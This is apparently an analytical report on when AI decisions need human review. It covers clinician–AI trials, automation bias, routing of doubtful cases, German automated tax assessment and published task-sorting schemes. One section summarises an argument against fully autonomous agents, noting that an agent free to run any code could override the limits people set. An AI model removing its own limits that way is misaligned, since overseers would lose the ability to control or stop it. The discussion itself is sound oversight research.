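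Most of those experiments predate the current generation of AI, but the pattern has held so far in newer ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and again found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only a small sample. The second figure also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured AI alone. Results varied widely between studies, so a bank can't use either average to predict what will happen to its loans.

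### Clinicians with language models

Trials with doctors mostly fit the same pattern. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better way for clinicians and AI to work together might help. They customised GPT-4 to give its own diagnosis, compare it with the clinician's and comment on the disagreements. In a randomised trial of 70 clinicians, those using either version of this system did better than those using conventional resources, but not better than the AI alone. The AI alone scored 87% in the detailed results and 90% in the abstract, and its lead over the clinicians who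 used it was too small to rule out chance.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered exam-style questions. Each physician recorded an answer, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose by almost twelve percentage points.

| Task and study | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
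|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult diagnoses, Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Difficult diagnoses with AI first, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Difficult diagnoses with AI second, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Dermatology questions, Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Fake hotel reviews, Cabrera and colleagues | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Bird identification, Cabrera and colleagues | 81% | 90% | 73% |

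Scores can be ranked within each row but not compared between rows. The combination beat the AI only on birds, where people alone were also better than the AI.

The dermatology study reports enough detail to fill in the review formula. The AI was wrong in 92 of 736 cases, so *p* is 12.5%. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *d* is about 34%. They finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, so *f* is about 10%. The final error rate was 17.4%, compared with 12.5% for the AI alone, so accepting every AI answer would have been more accurate. With those values of *d* and *f*, review reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 24% of cases.

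In 61 of the 67 cases, the physicians had started with a wrong answer and failed to switch to the AI's correct one. A reviewer who only approves or rejects may behave differently. The physicians also had no information that the AI lacked, such as findings from examining a patient. The passenger in Wu and colleagues' airline case improved the result by telling the agent which cabin to book, which the agent could not have worked out alone. A lending manager who telephones the baker can also add new information, but one who only rereads the accounts is more like the physicians in the dermatology study.

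Other recent results suggest that AI assistance helps people, but they don't establish whether the person adds anything to the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, lowers *d*. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and, less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5% among very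 experienced ones.

An AI can also make reviewers worse at catching what it misses. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Reviewers who concentrate on what the software has marked may look less carefully at the rest.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Those who could consult error-free AI advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the physicians did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group,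 so the course may have helped somewhat.

These experiments included far more AI errors than a good system makes, and in some other studies people followed fewer of the AI's mistakes. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted its error with harmful effect in 12 of those 120. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, although 38 of those switches were from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

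*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who received a chatbot's report and the notes of those who didn't. This is some evidence against the idea that physicians copied the report wholesale, but weak evidence about whether it influenced their decisions, since a doctor can adopt a suggestion and write it up in the usual way.

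People can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. In the formula, this raises *f*. Simply warning reviewers to be sceptical could therefore make decisions worse, because they might reject more correct results even as they catch more errors.

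### Biased advice and invisible errors

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what people do with biased hiring advice. Their 528 participants were members of the US public recruited online, not professional recruiters. In each round they had four minutes to choose three of five applicants for a job. Four applicants were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. The fifth was plainly unsuitable.

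Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices closely matched its recommendations. Even participants who said the advice was poor or unimportant followed it in some conditions.

Closer review of each shortlist would not have corrected the bias, because the four applicants were equally good and no single shortlist was wrong. The bias becomes visible only when somebody compares many decisions, which a recruiter reading one shortlist can't do.

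Hospitals had a related problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that hundreds of US hospitals used it before an independent evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance of noticing how often it failed.

### Does sign-off mainly assign blame?

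If reviewers often fail to catch errors, organisations may have another motive for keeping them, such as having someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, contrasts a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, with a "moral crumple zone", which protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but they were working with misleading instruments that other people had designed, in a plant whose managers had ignored earlier problems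 with the pipes.

A lending manager with two minutes per case could end up in the same position. If she approves a bad loan, the file shows her name but probably not who decided that two minutes was enough. Elish's criticism is much weaker when the manager is meaningfully involved, because it is then fair to hold her responsible for what she approves.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms and argued that these policies have two flaws. First, most evidence suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.

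The first claim now looks too sweeping, because people improve results on some tasks, such as identifying birds. The second claim could hold even if reviewers are sometimes useful. A public body that calls its algorithm safe because an official checks every case is making a factual claim, but it rarely publishes figures to support it.

Green proposes that governments adopt "institutional oversight" rather than remove the official or ban algorithms altogether. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then win public approval before using it. Public approval seems excessive for a private bank's small loans, but requiring evidence makes just as much sense there. Institutional oversight also lets someone notice patterns that individual reviewers can't see.

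### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One reply to these criticisms is to improve the review. If seeing a recommendation makes reviewers more likely to agree with it, they could decide before they see it.

Everett and colleagues tested whether clinicians do better when they see the AI's opinion before or after judging a case themselves. Those who saw it first scored 85% overall, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher, which was statistically significant. Clinicians in the judge-first group pasted their own answers into the AI, and its analysis seems to have drawn on them even though it was instructed not to. To keep the two opinions independent, the software also shouldn't receive the reviewer's opinion before it produces its own.

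*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. This also counts somewhat against having the two work in a strict sequence.

Average accuracy may be the wrong test of judging first, though. When the AI is usually right, any procedure that makes people more likely to follow it will raise their accuracy. Judging first is meant to protect against the AI's mistakes, so a fair test would compare both orders on cases where the AI is wrong. The dermatology study used only one order, but it shows that the protection is incomplete. Physicians who had already recorded a correct answer abandoned it in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI disagreed and was wrong.

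ScreenTrustCAD also tested a stricter version, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, in which AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists couldn't see its results. Scans above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them, and this outperformed conventional reading. A bank could copy it by having a manager and the AI assess large loans separately and sending disagreements to a second manager. That would cost more than an ordinary sign-off, but the first manager would judge each loan without being influenced by the AI's assessment.

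### Explanations and feedback

Showing the AI's reasons is a popular remedy, but its results are mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't prevent the harm. Cited sources can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the dermatology study, physicians who began with the right answer resisted wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did.

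Explanations may work better if reviewers later learn the correct answer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions that gave participants feedback on the correct answers. When participants received both explanations and feedback, person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.3, though the margin of error included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (*g* = −0.31). No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

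Researchers can easily give people feedback on their decisions in a laboratory, but a lending manager may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. The bank would have to create feedback for her, for instance by having her assess old loan applications whose outcomes are known.

### Planted errors, samples and doubtful cases

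An organisation can measure *d* by planting known errors in the review queue. If a manager catches 25 of 50, her detection rate is probably between 36% and 64%. The bank must also plant correct results to estimate *f*, or she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, and the bank must remove them before they reach an applicant.

Researchers already test people with planted errors. The trial of AI-trained physicians used deliberate errors, and Wilson and colleagues used an unsuitable fifth applicant as an attention check, which participants failed in 345 of 2,300 rounds. These experiments support using planted errors to measure reviewers, but they don't show that expecting such errors makes reviewers more alert, because none compared reviewers who expected them with reviewers who didn't.

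Checking a random sample mainly measures *p*. If reviewers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen results, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, provided the reviewers would have recognised any error. With the time saved, a few people could investigate each sampled case thoroughly. But the unsampled results would still be fully automated, as with the recruiter's sample of rejected applications.

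The formula supports reviewing only doubtful cases, because review helps most where *p* is high. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and can flag 1,000 doubtful cases that contain 80 of those errors. The reviewer who corrects half of all errors and spoils 1% of correct results would fix 40 errors in that group and introduce about nine. Reviewing only the flagged cases would therefore cut the overall error rate from 1% to 0.69%, while reviewing every case would raise it to 1.49%.

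The Swedish mammography trial is the best test of adjusting human effort to risk, although it varied the number of radiologists and always used at least one. After the chest X-ray study, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard proposed going further by having AI alone read the cases where it is confident. Clinicians would handle the rest and see the AI's advice only when they were unsure. This relies on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Even in the favourable example above, 20 of the 9,000 results that no person sees would be wrong.

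## Full automation: what it means to leave the person out

A decision is fully automated if no person made or approved it in that particular case. If a bank's AI settles 9,000 loan applications and passes 1,000 doubtful ones to a manager, the bank has fully automated the 9,000, however carefully the manager handles the rest. The chance to veto a decision, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, doesn't count as approval if nobody looked at the case in time.

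### The human roles that remain

People who no longer decide individual cases can still do five other jobs.

| Role | At a bank that automates small loans | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims and limits | Directors cap the loans at 5,000 and decide how many defaults to accept | They cannot foresee every kind of applicant |
| Monitoring | An analyst watches refusal rates and pauses the system if they jump | An error present from the start causes no jump |
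| Auditing samples | A manager reworks finished cases from the original documents | Applicants outside the sample gain nothing unless the bank reopens similar cases |
| Hearing appeals | A manager reconsiders refusals and can reverse them | Many people never appeal |
| Answering for harm | A named executive explains failures, and the bank pays compensation | Payment may come too late to save a business |

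A fully automated decision is one that no person made, but it can still be accountable if somebody has to explain it, correct it and compensate for the harm. Automation did not protect Uber when the Dutch authority fined it over decisions that, by the authority's findings, no person had made. A committee of people who vote in secret and give no reasons, by contrast, is hard to hold to account.

When a loan decision is fully automated, nobody at the bank can give the baker their own reasons for refusing her, because no person made the decision. The executive can still explain the rules, the evidence for using them and what the system recorded about her application. That is probably enough for a small loan, provided the executive has the power to switch the system off. Without that power, the executive is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they can't control.

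### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Routing means dividing the cases within one task, so that AI decides some and people decide others. The simplest method is to compare expected costs. Suppose an error costs 500, a person errs in 3% of cases, and each human decision takes 8 in staff time. The expected cost of a human decision is then 0.03 × 500 + 8 = 23. If the AI costs almost nothing to run, its expected cost is its error probability times 500, so it is cheaper than a person in cases where that probability is below 4.6%.

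In general, AI should decide a case when *q* < *h* + (*c* − *a*)/*L*. Here *q* and *h* are the probabilities that the AI and the person get that case wrong, *a* and *c* are the costs of an AI decision and a human one, and *L* is the cost of an error.

The threshold is above the person's 3% error rate because human decisions cost money. If the AI errs on 4.5% of 1,000 cases, it makes 15 more errors than a person would, which cost 7,500, but it saves 8,000 in staff time. The bank keeps the savings, while applicants may bear most of the cost of the extra errors. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore set *L* too low and automate too much.

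| Cost of an error | AI should decide if its error probability is below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 19% |
| 500 | 4.6% |
| 5,000 | 3.16% |
| 50,000 | 3.016% |

When errors are very expensive, staff costs hardly matter and the AI has to be about as accurate as the person.

The 3% is an average, and people also find some cases harder than others. If the manager errs in 10% of the cases that the AI finds doubtful, her expected cost on those is 58 and the threshold rises to 11.6%. Suppose the AI finds 9,000 of 10,000 cases clear and errs in 0.5% of them, but errs in 15% of the other 1,000.

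| Who decides | Errors | Cost of errors | Staff cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 300 | 150,000 | 80,000 | 230,000 |
| AI decides everything | 195 | 97,500 | Almost nothing | 97,500 |
| AI decides clear cases, people doubtful ones | 145 | 72,500 | 8,000 | 80,500 |

The economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky reached a similar conclusion in 2025, according to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026). They found that the best policy was to let AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Once cases were divided this way, showing people the AI's predictions added little, because they gave the predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI seemed sure.

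This depends on how accurately the AI estimates its chance of error. If it estimates a 2% chance of error for a group of cases but gets 6% of them wrong, the bank will automate cases it should have sent to the manager. Auditors can check the estimates by comparing them with actual error rates, especially for cases just below the threshold.

An AI may also be confidently wrong about something it has never seen, so unfamiliar cases need a separate rule. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for inspecting the paint on car parts. The AI normally accepts or rejects each part without help, but a person checks its decisions when the factory introduces a new part. This task suits automation because mistakes cost little and the factory has thousands of past examples. Marx and colleagues would not let AI choose the site for a new factory,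 because that decision is rare, expensive to reverse and dependent on knowledge scattered across many sources.

### When partial automation is cheaper

The routing rule treats the AI's accuracy as fixed, but a firm can often pay for a more accurate system. Li and colleagues modelled a firm that chooses how much accuracy to buy. Each improvement saves some labour but costs more than the one before, so the firm should stop when the next improvement would cost more than it saves. People do the remaining work. In radiology, for example, AI might narrow a long list of possible findings to a few, and the radiologist would choose among them.

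To estimate these costs, the researchers trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations. They estimate that a small system for sorting images into two classes could replace about 80% of the labour. Using four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large would raise that share only to 91%. With 500 classes, the same expansion would raise the share from 35% to 75%.

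They then applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, such as inspecting luggage and identifying animals. The table shows how the pay for visual work that AI could technically do would be divided if the work were done at the lowest cost.

| Who shares one AI system | Partly automated | Fully automated | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in one occupation at one firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
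| Everyone in the US doing the same task in the same occupation | 3.8% | 95.8% | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement, both during a transition and in the long run. Their figures support this for firms that build their own systems. But when everyone shares a system, the development cost per user is so small that full automation takes over almost completely. Many firms now rent AI from a few large suppliers, so the second row may be closer to their situation, although the researchers treat it as an upper bound.

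Even when systems are shared, a task's complexity affects how fully it is automated. With one system per industry, nearly all the automatable visual work of airport security screeners would be fully automated. Zoologists' automatable visual work would be only partly automated, because they may have to distinguish more than 250 kinds of animal.

In this study, "fully automated" means that AI does all the visual work in a task. A person may still do the rest, including making the decision. The model sets accuracy at the level of current workers, and the study leaves the differing costs of errors to future research. A bank could use the model to see when automation would save labour, but not whether the mistakes would be tolerable.

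### German tax assessments and the bar on discretion

Since 2017, § 155(4) of the German tax code (reproduced by the publisher Haufe) has allowed tax offices to issue, correct and withdraw assessments entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), a law journal chapter on automated administration, lists three such reasons: a risk-management program flags the return, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer asks for an official by filling in a designated section of the form.

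This is routing with two useful additions. The random check can catch errors the risk program misses, and taxpayers can bring in a person before the decision instead of appealing afterwards.

Officials still handle most German income tax returns. The Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), a government answer to a parliamentary question, gives the share of income tax assessments issued by machine as 12.9% in 2022, 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024. Taxpayers filed 81.1% of returns electronically in 2024, so paper forms explain only a small part of the work still done by officials.

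Legal scholars have debated whose decision a fully automated tax assessment is, since an administrative act normally expresses an authority's intention and no official formed one. The tax code settles this by treating the intention as formed when the machine finishes processing. The assessment is therefore the tax office's own act, and the office must defend it if the taxpayer objects.

The general rule for other authorities is stricter. Under § 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion (a choice between several lawful outcomes) nor a margin of judgement (an assessment that courts review only to a limited extent). Broadcasting fee notices can meet this test, and *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern) permits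 their full automation. Vehicle registration is another of the few examples so far.

This line is easier to apply than Schneier's distinction between fact and judgment, because lawyers can usually tell from a statute whether it grants discretion. But it doesn't always match which decisions can be automated. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that a decision may depend on a phrase such as "prevailing public interest", which leaves no discretion in law but is too complex for the fixed-rule programs that authorities mostly use. A statute may also give an authority discretion in a case where only one outcome is defensible, and automation may then be lawful.

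Language models weaken the technical case for the rule, since people can at least try using them to weigh a public interest, but they don't affect the argument that the legislature gave the choice to an official.

Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 does not exclude discretionary decisions from full automation, but it requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. Authorities must also offer advice and hearings in non-digital form, with contact details that are easy to find. The act gives authorities more freedom than the federal rule, but it protects people only if the checks are thorough and staff respond when contacted.

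### A diagnosis without a clinician

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. Without needing a clinician to interpret the images, the software then reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist or return for screening in twelve months.

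The trial behind the decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of those without it. A good specialist might miss fewer than 13% of cases, but many people with diabetes don't get a yearly eye examination and might not be diagnosed at all without the software.

People still set the limits of the device's use and deal with many of its results. The regulator excluded some groups, such as patients who have had retinal laser treatment or surgery. A specialist examines the patients the device refers, and so can correct a false alarm within weeks. A missed case gets no such check, and the patient may go home reassured. Audits should therefore concentrate on the patients the device clears.

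### When one fault reaches every case

The objection from repeated errors runs as follows:

1. One system decides every case.
2. It makes the same mistake whenever the same circumstances recur.
3. Nobody who looks at individual cases is there to notice.
4. A single fault can therefore harm far more people than one official's mistake.

The objection gets stronger when organisations share a system. If five banks each wrongly refuse 3% of sound borrowers and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will refuse fewer than one sound borrower in forty million. If they all use the same model with the same rules, they will all refuse the same 3%. Real banks' mistakes are never wholly unrelated, but borrowers still lose the chance of a second opinion when every bank uses the same system. In Li and colleagues' model, this same sharing makes full automation cheap.

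A repeated error is easier to correct once somebody finds it and has a duty to act, because one change to the software fixes every future case. In *Sonderausgabenabzug der Kirchensteuer* (2025), Bavaria's audit court, the ORH, found that tax offices had issued millions of assessments with the wrong church tax deduction, although they held all the data needed to calculate it. The errors hurt taxpayers more often than they helped them, and the finance ministry had known of the problem since at least 2011.

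The audit court did not attribute these errors to full automation, and officials probably handled many of the assessments. Neither having people in the process nor knowing about the fault stopped it from repeating, so the case counts against the third premise as much as it supports the second.

### Whom the averages and the appeals leave out

An average error rate can fall while one group is treated much worse. Suppose people err in 3% of 10,000 cases, at the same rate for every group. The AI that replaces them errs in 1% of the 9,500 ordinary cases and 12% of the 500 unusual ones, perhaps those of applicants with foreign documents. Total errors fall from 300 to 155, but errors in the small group rise from 15 to 60.

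These figures show that the organisation should measure errors by group and could send the 500 to people, not that people should decide all 10,000 cases. To do either, the organisation has to know which groups to look for, and it may hold no data on the relevant characteristic.

Appeals are supposed to catch errors that the measurements miss, but this depends on people knowing that a decision was wrong, knowing that they can challenge it, and having the time and confidence to do so. If only 10 of 100 wrongly refused applicants appeal and 8 of them win, 92 wrongful refusals stand. People who gain from an error have no reason to appeal, so some errors will never appear in the appeal figures. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system works well.

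An organisation can reduce this problem by treating each successful appeal as a sign that other cases may have the same fault. If the bank finds that its AI treated the baker's oven as a yearly expense, it can search for other refused applicants with large one-off purchases and reopen their cases without waiting for them to complain. Full automation makes this search easier, provided the system recorded the information it used for each decision.

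### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents on five levels and argues against building those at the highest level at all. At the lowest level, a model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides whether to continue. At the top, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

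"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues that developers should stop at semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. It gives three main reasons: risks to people increase as users give up control, an agent free to write and run any code could override the limits that people set, and full autonomy has no clear benefit to justify these risks.

The second premise is the strongest, because a limit offers little protection if the agent can remove it. The evidence for the first is less direct, because Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, products and news about agents and assessed how autonomy might affect fourteen values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, but did not measure how often agents at each level caused harm. The third premise is also disputable, since they find that some benefits, such as efficiency and help for users,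 can grow with autonomy. They could reply that semi-autonomous agents already provide most of those benefits.

Full autonomy in their sense differs from full automation. The German tax program issues assessments that no person approves, but it follows fixed rules and cannot rewrite them. An agent that can write and run any code could still submit every finished result to a manager for approval. So their argument is a good reason to prevent any automated system from changing its own limits and to make sure that a person can stop it, but it is no reason to stop automating tax assessments.

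Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The example supports keeping people in decisions where one error could be catastrophic, especially if they have an independent source to check, but it is much weaker support for keeping them in a decision about a loan of 5,000.

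### The cost of waiting for a person

A fair comparison has to include the harm that human decisions can do. According to the bill that introduced automated tax assessment, published by the Bundestag, without reform the tax administration might become unable to perform its duties as the constitution requires. In 2024, German tax offices had about 6,900 unfilled posts. An office without enough staff may have to choose between automating simple returns and making everyone wait.

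The routing rule can easily account for delay. If waiting for a person costs the applicant 10, the cost of a human decision rises from 23 to 33, and a nearly free AI should decide whenever its error probability is below 6.6%. Waiting could cost far more for someone who needs a benefit payment to cover the rent. But an organisation that understaffs its human service can't fairly cite the resulting queue as proof that people are too slow.

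People are also inconsistent. Two applicants with the same accounts may get different answers because they reached different managers, or the same manager on different days. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that mood, hunger and lack of sleep don't affect AI agents as they affect people. But they add that language models can also answer similar cases differently, and that treating everyone alike can disadvantage those who need more help.

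Fixed-rule programs avoid the first of these problems, which is one reason they suit tax assessments and fee notices. A bank that uses a language model should test it by submitting the same application many times, then changing details that should not matter, such as the order of the documents. If the answer changes, the application belongs with the doubtful cases.

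## Sorting tasks into the three categories

The routing rule divides the cases within a task, but only after somebody has decided that AI may settle any of them. A large organisation may have hundreds of tasks to sort, and two managers who sort by instinct will often put the same task in different categories. Several researchers and governments have published schemes that could make the sorting more consistent. These schemes mostly measure how much harm an error could do or how well AI performs. They treat whether somebody is owed a human decision as one factor among many at best, but an organisation should settle that question before it scores anything.

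### What the published schemes measure

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme for everyday teams, the Human–AI Integration Framework. A team rates each task on four inputs: how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error could do, and how well AI has performed that type of task. The team then uses a matrix to convert the ratings into one of four tiers or an "AI-restricted" label, which bans AI from the task.

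| Structure | Verifiability | AI's record on the task | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High | High | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
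| Low on either | Low on either | Any | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Any | Any | Unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

At Tier 1 a person does the work with AI's help. At Tier 2 AI produces the result and a person reviews all of it before delivery, which makes the task human-preferred if the organisation also discloses the arrangement. Tiers 3 and 4 are both fully automated. At Tier 3 people check a sample afterwards, starting with 20%, and at Tier 4 they handle exceptions and audit the work periodically. Every AI result has a named owner, but at the higher tiers the owner may only confirm that the monitoring worked, and so has not necessarily signed off on the result.

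The matrix has no row for 21 of the 108 combinations its inputs allow, including a well-defined, easily checked task on which AI's record is still emerging. In Bara's own example, an imaginary software team rates AI's record on a user documentation update as emerging, and both verifiability and harm as medium, and puts the task in Tier 2. But for those ratings the matrix gives Tier 1 if the task's structure is medium or low, and no tier if the structure is high. The team moves the task to Tier 1 after the documentation needs heavy revision. Bara describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates and leaves testing with real teams to future work.

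Under the framework, an AI system with no record on a type of task counts as unproven, however capable it is in general, and can improve its rating only through results on that type of task. This rule is worth adopting even without the rest of the framework.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, measured what AI agents could take over across the whole economy. They had two language models rate all 18,796 tasks in O\*NET at one of four levels:

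- No meaningful role: an agent can't do or noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task.
- Augmentation: a person does the task with AI's help at each step.
- Partial delegation: an agent carries out substantial steps, but a person must still do something essential or correct the work before use.
- Full delegation: a person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

At least partly delegable tasks made up 35.2% of task time, and fully delegable tasks made up 2.5%, weighted by employment in 146 countries. Full delegation was most common for tasks that take a person about twelve minutes.

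The raters also recorded four barriers: a task may need a physical presence, a person whom the law or a licence holds accountable, trust built face to face, or access to systems that an agent wouldn't normally reach. The accountability barrier is hard to reconcile with the instruction to judge technical feasibility and ignore the law. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño place a radiology report below full delegation because a licensed radiologist has to sign it, so a low level can mean either that AI lacks the ability or that the law forbids it. An organisation can use the barriers to see which reason applies, and they are probably more useful to it than the levels. A rating of full delegation doesn't determine the category either, because the person who accepts the result may or may not have examined it.

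Canada's scheme has been in force since 2019 and applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and the percentage scored determines which of four impact levels applies. Under the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, decisions at Levels I and II may be made without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

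That clearly links a score to a human role, but the score adds together points from different kinds of questions. Those on the decision itself and its impact carry at most 60 points, about 36% of the total, and Level III starts at 51%. A decision with the worst possible answers to all of them would therefore still be at Level II if the project scored nothing elsewhere. Real projects will score points on other questions too, but a person's right to a human decision shouldn't depend on how a department stores its data, which is worth up to 55 points. Good safeguards can also lower the level. A project with 88 points scores 52%, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, it may deduct 15%, which takes the project down to Level II.

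The Australian Government's *Appendix D* requires agencies to classify their uses of AI by seven patterns, such as analytics, coding and decision-making, and six domains, such as service delivery. This should help the public see where agencies use AI. The classification gives no guidance on who should decide, because the decision-making pattern covers both software that refuses a benefit and software that makes a recommendation to an official.

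*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) presents a rubric to help organisations choose between automation, AI advice to a person who decides, and sustained collaboration. Its criteria include the task's complexity, uncertainty and stakes, as well as whether people enjoy the task, need to keep the skill, and gain knowledge from doing it that they will need for the next task. The researchers tried the rubric on analyses of how experts annotate genomes, curate biological collections and crystallise proteins.

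A simpler matrix from MIT CISR, a research centre for information systems, uses only ambiguity and risk. One of its examples is One NZ, a telecoms company whose AI agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Main omission | Testing or use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAIF | Structure, verifiability, harm and AI's record | Reasons of principle | An invented example, no field test |
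| Delegation Divide | What agents can do, and four barriers | Whether anyone should approve the result | Agreement between raters |
| Canada | Points for risk across a project | Decisions that no score could release | Real use by federal agencies since 2019 |
| Australia | Kind of use and area of government | How much human involvement a use needs | Compulsory for agencies under the government's AI policy |
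| Irons and colleagues | Task features, effects on workers, reasons for using AI | What current AI can do | A preliminary trial on three scientific tasks |

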